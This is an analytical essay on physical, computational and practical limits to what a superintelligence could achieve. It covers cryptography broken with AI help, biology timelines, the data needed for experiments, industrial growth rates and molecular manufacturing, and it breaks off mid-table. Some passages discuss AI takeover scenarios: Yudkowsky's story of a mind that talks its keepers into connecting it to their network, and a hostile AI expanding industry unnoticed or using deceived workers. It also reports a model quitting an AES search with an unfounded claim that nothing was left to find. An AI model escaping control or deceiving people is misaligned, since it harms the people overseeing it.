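One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing their wavefunction on a grid with only ten points in each direction for each electron takes 10⁸⁴ values. No ordinary computer could store these values, let alone calculate them, even if it used every atom in the observable universe as memory.

Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular method uses the density of electrons at each point and ignores their separate arrangements, so its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. In its simplest form, it often gets the band gap, a property that determines the colour of an LED and how a transistor behaves, wrong by a factor of two. A better method, whose computing time grows as the fourth power, has still missed the measured value for diamond by about 8 per cent. If the first method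 took a minute for 100 electrons and the second took 100 minutes, then 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the first and 19,000 years with the second.

No one knows how much further a superintelligence could go. The exact physics of a folding protein is just as intractable, yet the AI system AlphaFold predicts the folded shapes far better than earlier methods did, because it learned from shapes that biologists had already measured. A useful answer can therefore be possible even when the exact calculation is too difficult. However, living things depend on proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins may be unusually easy to predict. For a machine part unlike anything in nature, an AI would have fewer examples to learn from, and a fast and accurate approximation may not exist.

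Quantum computers would help with some of these calculations. About 280 perfect quantum bits could represent all 10⁸⁴ values at once, although nobody could read them all out. Some questions about electrons are probably hard even for a quantum computer. When a calculation isn't accurate enough, a chemist can make the material and measure it instead.

### Counting to 2²⁵⁶

An approximate answer is no use when the task is to find a secret key, because a key that is almost right opens nothing. Many encryption systems use keys of 256 bits, which gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys. Suppose an attacker's computer merely counts through them, without stopping to test any. Each step overwrites at least one bit, so at the Landauer limit for room temperature the count takes at least

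1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its ten-billion-year life. The attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns, several times the number of stars in the Milky Way.

A computer that erased nothing could avoid this energy use, but trying every key would still take too many steps to be practical, however intelligent the machine. At 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even Lloyd's imaginary laptop would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years. A quantum computer could in theory search the keys in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

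But instead of trying every key, an intelligent attacker might steal the right one or find a mathematical shortcut that makes most of the search unnecessary. The energy calculation rules out only trying every key, and nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists.

### Limits that nobody had proved

Much of what people call impossible in computing is of this second kind. Experts have looked for a fast method for years and failed, so they assume that none exists and build on that assumption. Even a proof that P and NP are different would not be enough for cryptographers, who need problems that are hard for nearly every key. Such a proof might show only that a few unusual cases are hard.

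In 2026 AI overturned several of these assumptions. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

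The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. The work of breaking a key grows exponentially with its size, so for the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, though HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. No one was using HAWK to protect real systems.

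The same project improved the best known attacks on a weakened form of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still completely impractical, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. At first, the model stopped looking and reported that researchers had studied AES too thoroughly for there to be anything left to find. It succeeded only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. A superintelligence that learned from human writing what was possible might start with some of the same mistaken assumptions.

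Checking a cryptographic attack can take longer than finding it. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because the attack is far too slow to run. The HAWK attack is easy to check, as the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key.

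The next assumptions to be disproved were more fundamental, but disproving them had far less practical effect. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower either exponent. They used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

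*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjectures that 3SUM has no truly subquadratic algorithm and that all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) has no truly subcubic one. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two computer scientists, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended it. Claude later verified the main results in Lean.

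The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change reduces the number of steps by about 1.6 per cent. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures overstate the new method's benefit because they leave out its enormous fixed overhead, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe it as potentially impractical in its current form. A superintelligence that disproved every assumption in computer science by margins this small would be no more powerful in practice.

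First versions often improve, though, and other researchers soon built on this one. The same month, Karingula and Lovett (2026) published a shorter argument in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, with help from a large group of AI agents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to extend their result to sums of four or more numbers. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, and a similar approach refuted the corresponding assumption for sums of five or any larger odd number of terms.

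Mathematicians had already proved that 3SUM takes about *n*² steps for any program that learns about the list only by testing whether weighted sums of up to three of its numbers are positive, negative or zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict that proof, because it does other things with the numbers. A proved limit on one way of solving a problem therefore may not apply to other ways.

Some unproved assumptions are more doubtful than others. One that survived concerns the problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. No known method for this is substantially better in general than trying every combination. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that 3SUM and shortest paths had long had fast solutions in certain idealised kinds of computation, and that nobody has found anything comparable for logical formulas. This is a reason to trust the remaining assumption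 more, but it isn't a proof.

The most consequential result has the fewest public details. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods. But both companies appear to take the weaknesses seriously, because they have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

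The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed for as long as people relied on these systems. The AI models found that the systems were less secure than many people had believed, but they broke no law of mathematics. The US standards that will replace the affected systems use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, but their security also depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

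## Experiments, factories and time

An AI needs only a computer to look for a weakness in a cipher. To look for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, it also needs cells, animals and patients, and to capture a large share of the Sun's energy, it needs an enormous number of machines. The near-term version of the claim assumes that a superintelligence could learn what it needed to know and build what it designed within years.

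### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known account of these delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", consisting of millions of copies of an AI. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work. Amodei asks what this country would achieve in its first five to ten years. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

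Amodei borrows his method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots are little use once it runs out of planes. In the same way, extra intelligence is little use to a project that lacks something else it needs. He lists five factors that could hold a project back, and suggests how intelligence might get round most of them.

| Factor | Amodei's example | A way round it |
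|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent tools that measure and control cells more precisely |
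| Constraints from people | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to limit the AI severely at first and less over time. He also thinks they would limit what an AI could gain by improving itself, because an even smarter AI would have to wait for the same experiments. His argument is about pace, so it bears mainly on the near-term version of the claim and does not challenge the eventual one.

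### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's central prediction is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these are new tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR.

He thinks more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists first noticed the CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes.

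Amodei is much more doubtful about a hundredfold gain, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a discovery takes 20 experiments, run one after another. Each takes three months, plus nine months in which the scientists think, raise money and write, so the discovery takes 20 years. An AI that did everything except the experiments instantly would finish in five years, only four times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, in two years, it would have to make the discovery with no more than eight experiments. A hundredfold gain would leave it about ten weeks, which is less than one experiment takes.

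Running many projects in parallel produces more discoveries per year but doesn't shorten any single project. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

Clinical trials are the longest wait, taking nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Amodei argues that much of this time goes on drugs that barely work, because only a large study can detect a small benefit. Other things being equal, the number of patients a trial needs does fall with the square of the effect size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth of the patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done so in about two.

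But fewer patients don't always mean a shorter trial. A vaccine trial finishes quickly in a pandemic because many people given a placebo soon catch the disease. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run until enough untreated people develop it, which takes years even if the drug is perfect. Amodei sees this problem with ageing. He thinks researchers most need a reliable early measure of how fast a person is ageing, and he admits that they might double the human lifespan within his ten years without yet knowing it.

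Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes how often trials succeed from how long they take. About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter trials fail. If better drug design raised the success rate from 10 to 50 per cent, companies would test two drugs for every one that succeeded, instead of ten, but each test could take as long as before. An AI would also need data from human patients to learn to design better drugs, so slow trials hold back drug design too.

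### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's predictions have become bolder and less qualified. In 2024 he thought that cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95 per cent or more, that some rare cancers might well persist, and that existing damage from Alzheimer's could be very hard to reverse. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), he said this would require people to apply AI at every step of biomedical research and development.

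In November he went further in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach replied that nobody could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Drug company executives are also sceptical, arguing that AI can't bypass drug development, trials and approval (Shrivastav, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*).

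The forecast's starting point also seems to have moved. In the essay, the five to ten years begin when the country of geniuses arrives. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei thought this was still a few years away. If it arrived in 2029, a decade counted from November 2026 would leave it about seven years. That is within his original range, but the trials would have to be unusually quick. To finish trials of today's average length by November 2036, a treatment would have to enter them by about May 2029, when the geniuses would barely have started work. The prediction therefore depends on faster trials at least as much as on intelligence.

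Amodei's timetable also assumes an AI that respects people's laws and wishes. Comments on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quote his interview with the journalist Ross Douthat. Amodei told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build automated factories there, but that human society can be changed humanely only so fast. His timetable therefore doesn't set an upper limit for a hostile superintelligence, which could ignore the rules for clinical trials, though its cell cultures would still grow no faster than anyone else's.

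### How many experiments a great mind would need

In the example of the 20 experiments, faster thinking gave a fourfold gain, and any further gain had to come from running fewer or quicker experiments. Yudkowsky thinks people wildly overestimate how many observations a much better mind would need.

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about a world where the average person is as clever as today's gifted students and Einsteins are common. One night the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering lasts about seven weeks and delivers 4.2 million bits (roughly half a megabyte). A second pattern arrives ten years later, followed by others. People work out that each pattern is a picture of objects in a world with five dimensions of space. After four pictures, they understand that world's physics well enough to predict the fifth picture almost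 exactly.

The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens who sent the pictures stand for us. The humans persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, and then take control. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

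Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. On average, one bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. To find the truth among *N* equally likely hypotheses, from experiments that each yield at most *b* bits, therefore takes at least

log₂ *N* / *b* experiments.

For a trillion hypotheses, log₂ *N* is about 40. If each experiment has only a yes-or-no result, finding the right hypothesis takes at least 40 experiments. A single experiment that measures the activity of thousands of genes might in principle be enough. Much of today's research is wasteful by this standard. If researchers learned only whether a drug trial had succeeded, a trial with a one-in-ten chance of success would yield less than half a bit of information on average.

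So the theoretical limit leaves a lot of room for a better scientist. But the formula counts only information that bears on the question, and many observations contain none. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by the physicist who blogs as titotal, uses the example of a falling apple. Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they hang half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. A billion hours of webcam footage wouldn't separate the two effects, since an apple may also change the flow of air around its neighbour. Measuring the attraction takes a deliberate experiment. When Henry Cavendish measured the force between two objects in the eighteenth century, he used a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a closed cage that kept out the wind.

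The pictures of an apple and some grass that titotal uses to illustrate the argument are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the simulated world they show.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal attacks, because putting an idea on a list doesn't require good reason to believe it. The story also relies on experiments. Its heroes read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. Later they send designs to alien laboratories and trick an alien into mixing the products.

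A real superintelligence would be in a similar position, since it could start from everything people have published. Several critics of Amodei think this would give it most of what it needs. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that a vastly more intelligent system could get around obstacles that look fundamental to us. Commenters add that people differ greatly in ability although their brains all run on about 20 watts, which suggests that returns to intelligence start to diminish only far above the human level. One also asks why anyone would need experiments in principle, given that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard.

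Other commenters reply that experiments also teach contingent facts, which the laws of physics leave open. The laws describe how things change but don't specify what exists. Physics permits countless kinds of cell, and the ones people have are the product of billions of years of accidents. To learn about a liver cell, even a mind that could calculate everything would have to look at one or read a report by someone who had.

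This reply is right, but it leaves open how much more observation is needed. Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that a clue to an important discovery can lie unused for decades in data that scientists already have. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) also describes a discovery made from existing data, in which Claude found a new family of molecular machinery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 AI agents searched a huge database of DNA, according to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, and they noticed the pattern without any new observations. But nobody at the company knows what the system does, and finding out what it is good for takes new data. Anthropic has built its own laboratory to test such ideas.

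Laboratory experiments also involve waiting, because cells take time to divide and mice take time to breed, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 575 years to think about what the pups might show. It would surely plan its next experiment extremely well, but it would probably run out of useful things to think about long before the pups were born. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* similarly argues, in response to Amodei's essay, that many of the obstacles in biology are biophysical rather than computational. A superintelligence would therefore gain a lot from better instruments and faster substitutes for mice, and its intelligence would help it design them.

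### Data that nobody has yet

For some skills, the training data may not exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most tasks leave behind only descriptions of the work. Programming is an exception because programmers have published an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. There is no comparable record of how to negotiate with a militia or win an election. A model trained on biographies of presidents learns to write like a biographer, but it doesn't learn how to become president.

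Reed doubts that simulation can replace real-world trials. AIs in a data centre would have to score their own practice elections, and without real voters they couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a better candidate. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Simulations would also lack some of the facts, because customers and voters form some preferences only in response to a new product or campaign.

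If Reed is right, the real world slows an AI down both while it is becoming a superintelligence and when it tries to use its knowledge. He concludes that general superintelligence won't arrive until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy.

One objection is that an AI might start out inexperienced but learn very fast, as clever people do in a new job. Reed answers that nobody can perfect a way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This part of his case is weaker, because developers already have many such problems, from programming, mathematics and the ordinary work that hundreds of millions of people bring to AI systems. His argument also offers little reassurance about hacking, because an AI can practise on copies of real systems.

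### Sensors and actuators

billjackson7 argues in *Interface bound agents #3* (2026) that an agent's sensors, such as cameras, and actuators, such as motors, physically limit what it can know and do, however intelligent it is. For example, if a microphone samples a sound *f* times a second, the recording can capture only frequencies up to *f*/2. Speech is intelligible at 8,000 samples a second, but at 100 the recording captures nothing above 50 hertz, and neither a person nor a superintelligence could follow the conversation.

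billjackson7's *Interface-bound agents #2* gives the standard equation that engineers use to describe an agent that keeps track of its surroundings:

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *L*(*y* − *Cx*).

Here *x* is the agent's estimate of the state of the world, *A* describes how the world changes by itself, and *Bu* is the effect of the agent's own actions. The sensor reading is *y*, and *Cx* is the reading the agent would expect if its estimate were right. The last term corrects the estimate when the actual reading differs from the expected one, and *L* sets the size of the correction. A more intelligent agent can have a better *A* and choose a better *L*, but it can't get information from *y* that the sensor didn't record.

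The same reasoning applies to the pinball example, where each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's path by at least five. To stop the error from growing and keep the ball on course, any player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information about the path per bounce. A fast camera supplies millions of times more than that.

As that comparison suggests, the limit is often loose. *Ultra Instinct* (evjang, 2025) cites estimates that people receive about a billion bits a second through their senses and consciously perceive about ten. An AI that used even a thousandth of the incoming data would take in 100,000 times as much as a person consciously perceives. Sensors can also record more than people expect. Researchers have recovered speech from silent high-speed video of a crisp packet by measuring how the sound made it vibrate.

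The number of bits an agent can send per second limits how many different instructions it can give, but not how much each one achieves. The genome of a common gut bacterium has about 4.6 million letters, each worth two bits. An AI with a connection of a million bits a second could send a laboratory a complete design of that length in about nine seconds. The laboratory would then need far longer to make the DNA and grow the cells. Bandwidth would therefore constrain a superintelligence that can only exchange short messages with a guard, but one with an ordinary internet connection would be limited more by which machines it could reach.

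### Fifty-three doublings

For the grandest feats, such as surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, the main question is how quickly industry could grow. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is an average of 55 gigawatts. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂ (3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 53.

The table shows how long this would take at three constant rates of growth, with two milestones on the way.

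| Power used | Doublings | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world now generates | 6 | 6 months | 6 years | 60 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 22 | 1.8 years | 22 years | 220 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 53 | 4.4 years | 53 years | 530 years |

How long the project takes depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. A superintelligence that began with a thousand times as much power would save only ten doublings. Depending on the doubling time, the project could take less than five years or more than five centuries. Most of the machines would have to be in space, because if growth continued on Earth, the waste heat would make the planet unliveable well before the twenty-second doubling.

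Some forecasters think progress could be very fast. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that within a year or two of starting to invent technologies, superhuman AI agents will probably have developed things like spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Fruit flies show that very fast growth is physically possible, since their population can double in days. But flies eat fruit that is already there, while factories need refined metal and purified silicon. For this sort of reason, Epoch AI treats the comparison as weak evidence.

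Damon Binder made the most relevant estimate. According to Epoch AI, he designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that it could double on a scale of weeks.

A rough check shows what that would take. Suppose a solar panel needs a time *T* to generate the energy that went into making it, and that all its output goes into making more panels. Capacity then doubles every

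*T* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*T*.

Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so a solar industry that ran only on its own power could double about every eight months. To double every four weeks, it would need equipment that generated that energy in about six weeks. Binder's result therefore depends on a design that takes far less energy to make than an ordinary panel, or on energy from elsewhere. A stripped-down design might reach six weeks, particularly in space, where it could stay in constant sunlight. Even if the industry doubled only every eight months, it would reach the Sun's output in about 35 years, provided the supply of materials and machines could keep up.

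According to Epoch AI's summary, *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, argues that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. The paper does not assume superintelligence. It combines a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. The title refers to how long the Sun takes to emit the energy for the launches. Fitting 53 doublings into 40 years would mean doubling every nine months, which is far slower than Binder's estimate but much faster than any heavy industry today sustains for long.

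In November 2026, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, objected that such rapid growth requires machines that have to be built first. The time needed to build them resembles the generation time in Ord's model of self-improving AI. Suppose a group of factories can copy all of its equipment within a month, except for one machine that takes two years to build. The group will have only one such machine for those two years, however quickly it copies everything else. It could start building ten more at once and have eleven at the end, but only if it already had the parts and tools for ten.

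McGrew's objection is strongest when applied to the start of the robot industry's growth. A mature robot industry might consist entirely of machines that other robots can copy quickly, and a superintelligence would presumably design it that way, with few kinds of part and no step that takes years. But the first such machines would still have to come from today's factories, which depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. The objection is a reason to expect a delay before the fast doublings begin, but it doesn't show that they would never begin. If the delay were ten years and the doubling time afterwards were a month, the industry would still be using the Sun's whole output in less than 15 years.

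A superintelligence could shorten the delay by taking over existing factories. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and were soon making tanks and aircraft in huge numbers, but the government had ordered the change and millions of people were willing to do the work. With the same help, an AI could probably convert a good deal of industry within a few years. An AI acting against people's wishes would have to get through the first and slowest doublings unnoticed, or use workers who didn't know what they were building. This is one reason people who expect a sudden takeover pay so much attention to molecular manufacturing, which might let a superintelligence start from a few vials of chemicals instead of an industry.

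## Molecular machines as a test case

Molecular manufacturing means using programmable machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. People who think a superintelligence could quickly approach the physical limits mention it more often than almost any other technology. It is a good test of their claim because scientists have argued about its physics for decades and experimenters have recently begun to produce results.

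The argument tends to combine three separate questions: whether engineers can extend the protein machinery of living cells, whether stiff machines made of something like diamond can work, and whether anyone could develop either kind quickly, with few trials.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecular assemblers, devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. As Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler expected them to build anything with absolute precision, make people nearly immortal and open up the solar system.

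Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, the method Drexler proposed, a machine presses one reactive molecule against a chosen spot, so that a reaction happens there and not at an identical spot next to it.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Tiny arms join molecules into parts, conveyors carry the parts away, and larger arms assemble them into products, which can include more factories. The factory would contain no living cells or free-roaming robots. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the factory's main input would be a simple fuel such as propane or acetylene. It would also need electricity and cooling.

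Such a factory could be very productive because small machines work fast. An arm a millionth as long moves a millionth as far, so at the same speed it makes a million times as many movements. Drexler calculated that each device could perform about a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, a machine made of a billion atoms could handle its own weight in about 17 minutes. If such machines doubled in number every hour, one could become a kilogram of machinery in 56 hours.

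Drexler wanted stiff materials because heat makes everything shake. If an arm has stiffness *s*, its tip typically strays from its intended position by

*σ* = √(*kT* / *s*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so this arm could reliably pick out one of them. An arm a hundred times softer would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom.

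All of this is exploratory engineering. Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse over better ones that were harder to check. His computers, for example, use sliding diamond rods instead of electricity.

### What living cells prove

Every living cell is full of molecular machines, which is the strongest evidence that such machines are possible. A ribosome reads genetic instructions three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing chain, which folds into a working protein. Some of these proteins are machines themselves, such as kinesin, which hauls cargo along fibres inside the cell at up to 200 steps a second. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and many kinds copy themselves in less than a day.

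Yudkowsky and Soares build on this in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on their book's website. They argue that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. It spreads improvements slowly. A mutation that raises an organism's reproductive success by 3 per cent takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution is also bad at producing designs that need several changes at once, whereas an engineer can make all the changes together. If a useful device requires five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five.

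Yudkowsky and Soares add that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Weak forces make it easy for evolution to modify proteins in small steps, but a designer could use stronger materials. Their example is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a longtime advocate of molecular manufacturing, designed in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre wide, filled with gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same volume. They think his exact design might well fail but expect some other substitute to greatly outperform natural blood.

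This argument proves that machines can build with molecular precision, copy themselves and produce objects as large as a redwood. It also answers the objection that evolution would already have produced diamond machines if they worked. But a design that evolution never produced may also not work. The weakness of proteins is partly useful, because many enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, work by changing shape. A stiff machine would have to do the same job another way.

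Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with proteins. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can assemble other materials, as they do when they build bone. A designer might therefore use ribosomes to make protein tools, use those tools to make stiffer ones, and so on. Drexler has proposed a similar series of stages. No known organism makes diamond, so living things are much better evidence for the early stages of this plan than for the last.

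### Proteins to order

Engineers are already extending the machinery of cells. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for the US government, describes a rotating protein motor that researchers could stop by adding zinc and restart by removing it. Other researchers had gotten cells to build proteins using amino acids that the normal genetic code does not include.

AI has since made protein design much faster. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a particular target. In July 2025, 16 per cent of its designs worked, whereas laboratories that screen thousands or millions of candidates usually find that fewer than 1 per cent do. If each design has an independent 16 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 at once has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one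 that works. A search that once took months or years can then take weeks.

AlphaFold and similar systems learned from protein shapes that took biologists decades to measure. Researchers have much less data on how proteins move, and according to Stanford University's review, AI may need a lot more before it can predict motion well. A molecular machine has to move, while an antibody mostly has to stick to something, so Chai-2's success rate is weak evidence of how often an AI could design a working motor.

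Whole cells are harder still. Even the simplest and most studied microbes depend on more than 70 genes whose function nobody knows. AI models can now write long stretches of new DNA, but people have to build and test the DNA to find out what it does, and testing has become a bottleneck. A superintelligence would presumably learn more from each test, but it would still have to fill gaps in its data.

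### The exchange with Smalley

The best-known critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules shaped like footballs. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

Smalley had two objections. To control a reaction, a machine would have to control several atoms at once, so it would need several fingers. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, and they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

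Drexler replied in 2003 that his machines neither had nor needed such fingers. They would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes already control reactions without a finger for each atom.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that the ones we know work in water and can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would bring the molecules together, and if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or aim for a different product. Smalley, unpersuaded, compared chemistry to love, which you can't produce by pushing a boy and a girl together. He thought the reactions that worked reliably when machines brought molecules together would make "a very, very short list".

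Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. Chemists make many things without water, and in 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But Smalley's last point was a good one. Whether a machine can make a particular product depends on finding a reliable reaction for every step, and in 2003 hardly anyone had tried to find such reactions.

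The National Research Council reached much the same conclusion three years later. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. It said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such factories would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments.

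### Eighteen carbon atoms

Scientists have moved single atoms since 1990, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon. Those atoms only rested on a surface, but building a solid object requires strong bonds, and by 2006 only a few experiments had controlled such bonds. The most useful of these experiments removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. An Australian project later used this technique to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

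CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that hopes to sell this kind of manufacturing, has now gone further by inverting the usual microscope. Normally a sharp needle scans a flat surface. The company instead moves a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on another piece of silicon, and each molecule serves as a needle and a tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) shows one of these molecules pulling a single chosen hydrogen atom off the chip.

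*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes using the method to add carbon. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, then remove the iodine. They bring the tool and the site together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond forms. When they pull back, the carbon pair usually stays on the chip. They placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in an X shape. They also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-carbon chains.

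A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports what happened on bare silicon. The table combines both sets of results.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
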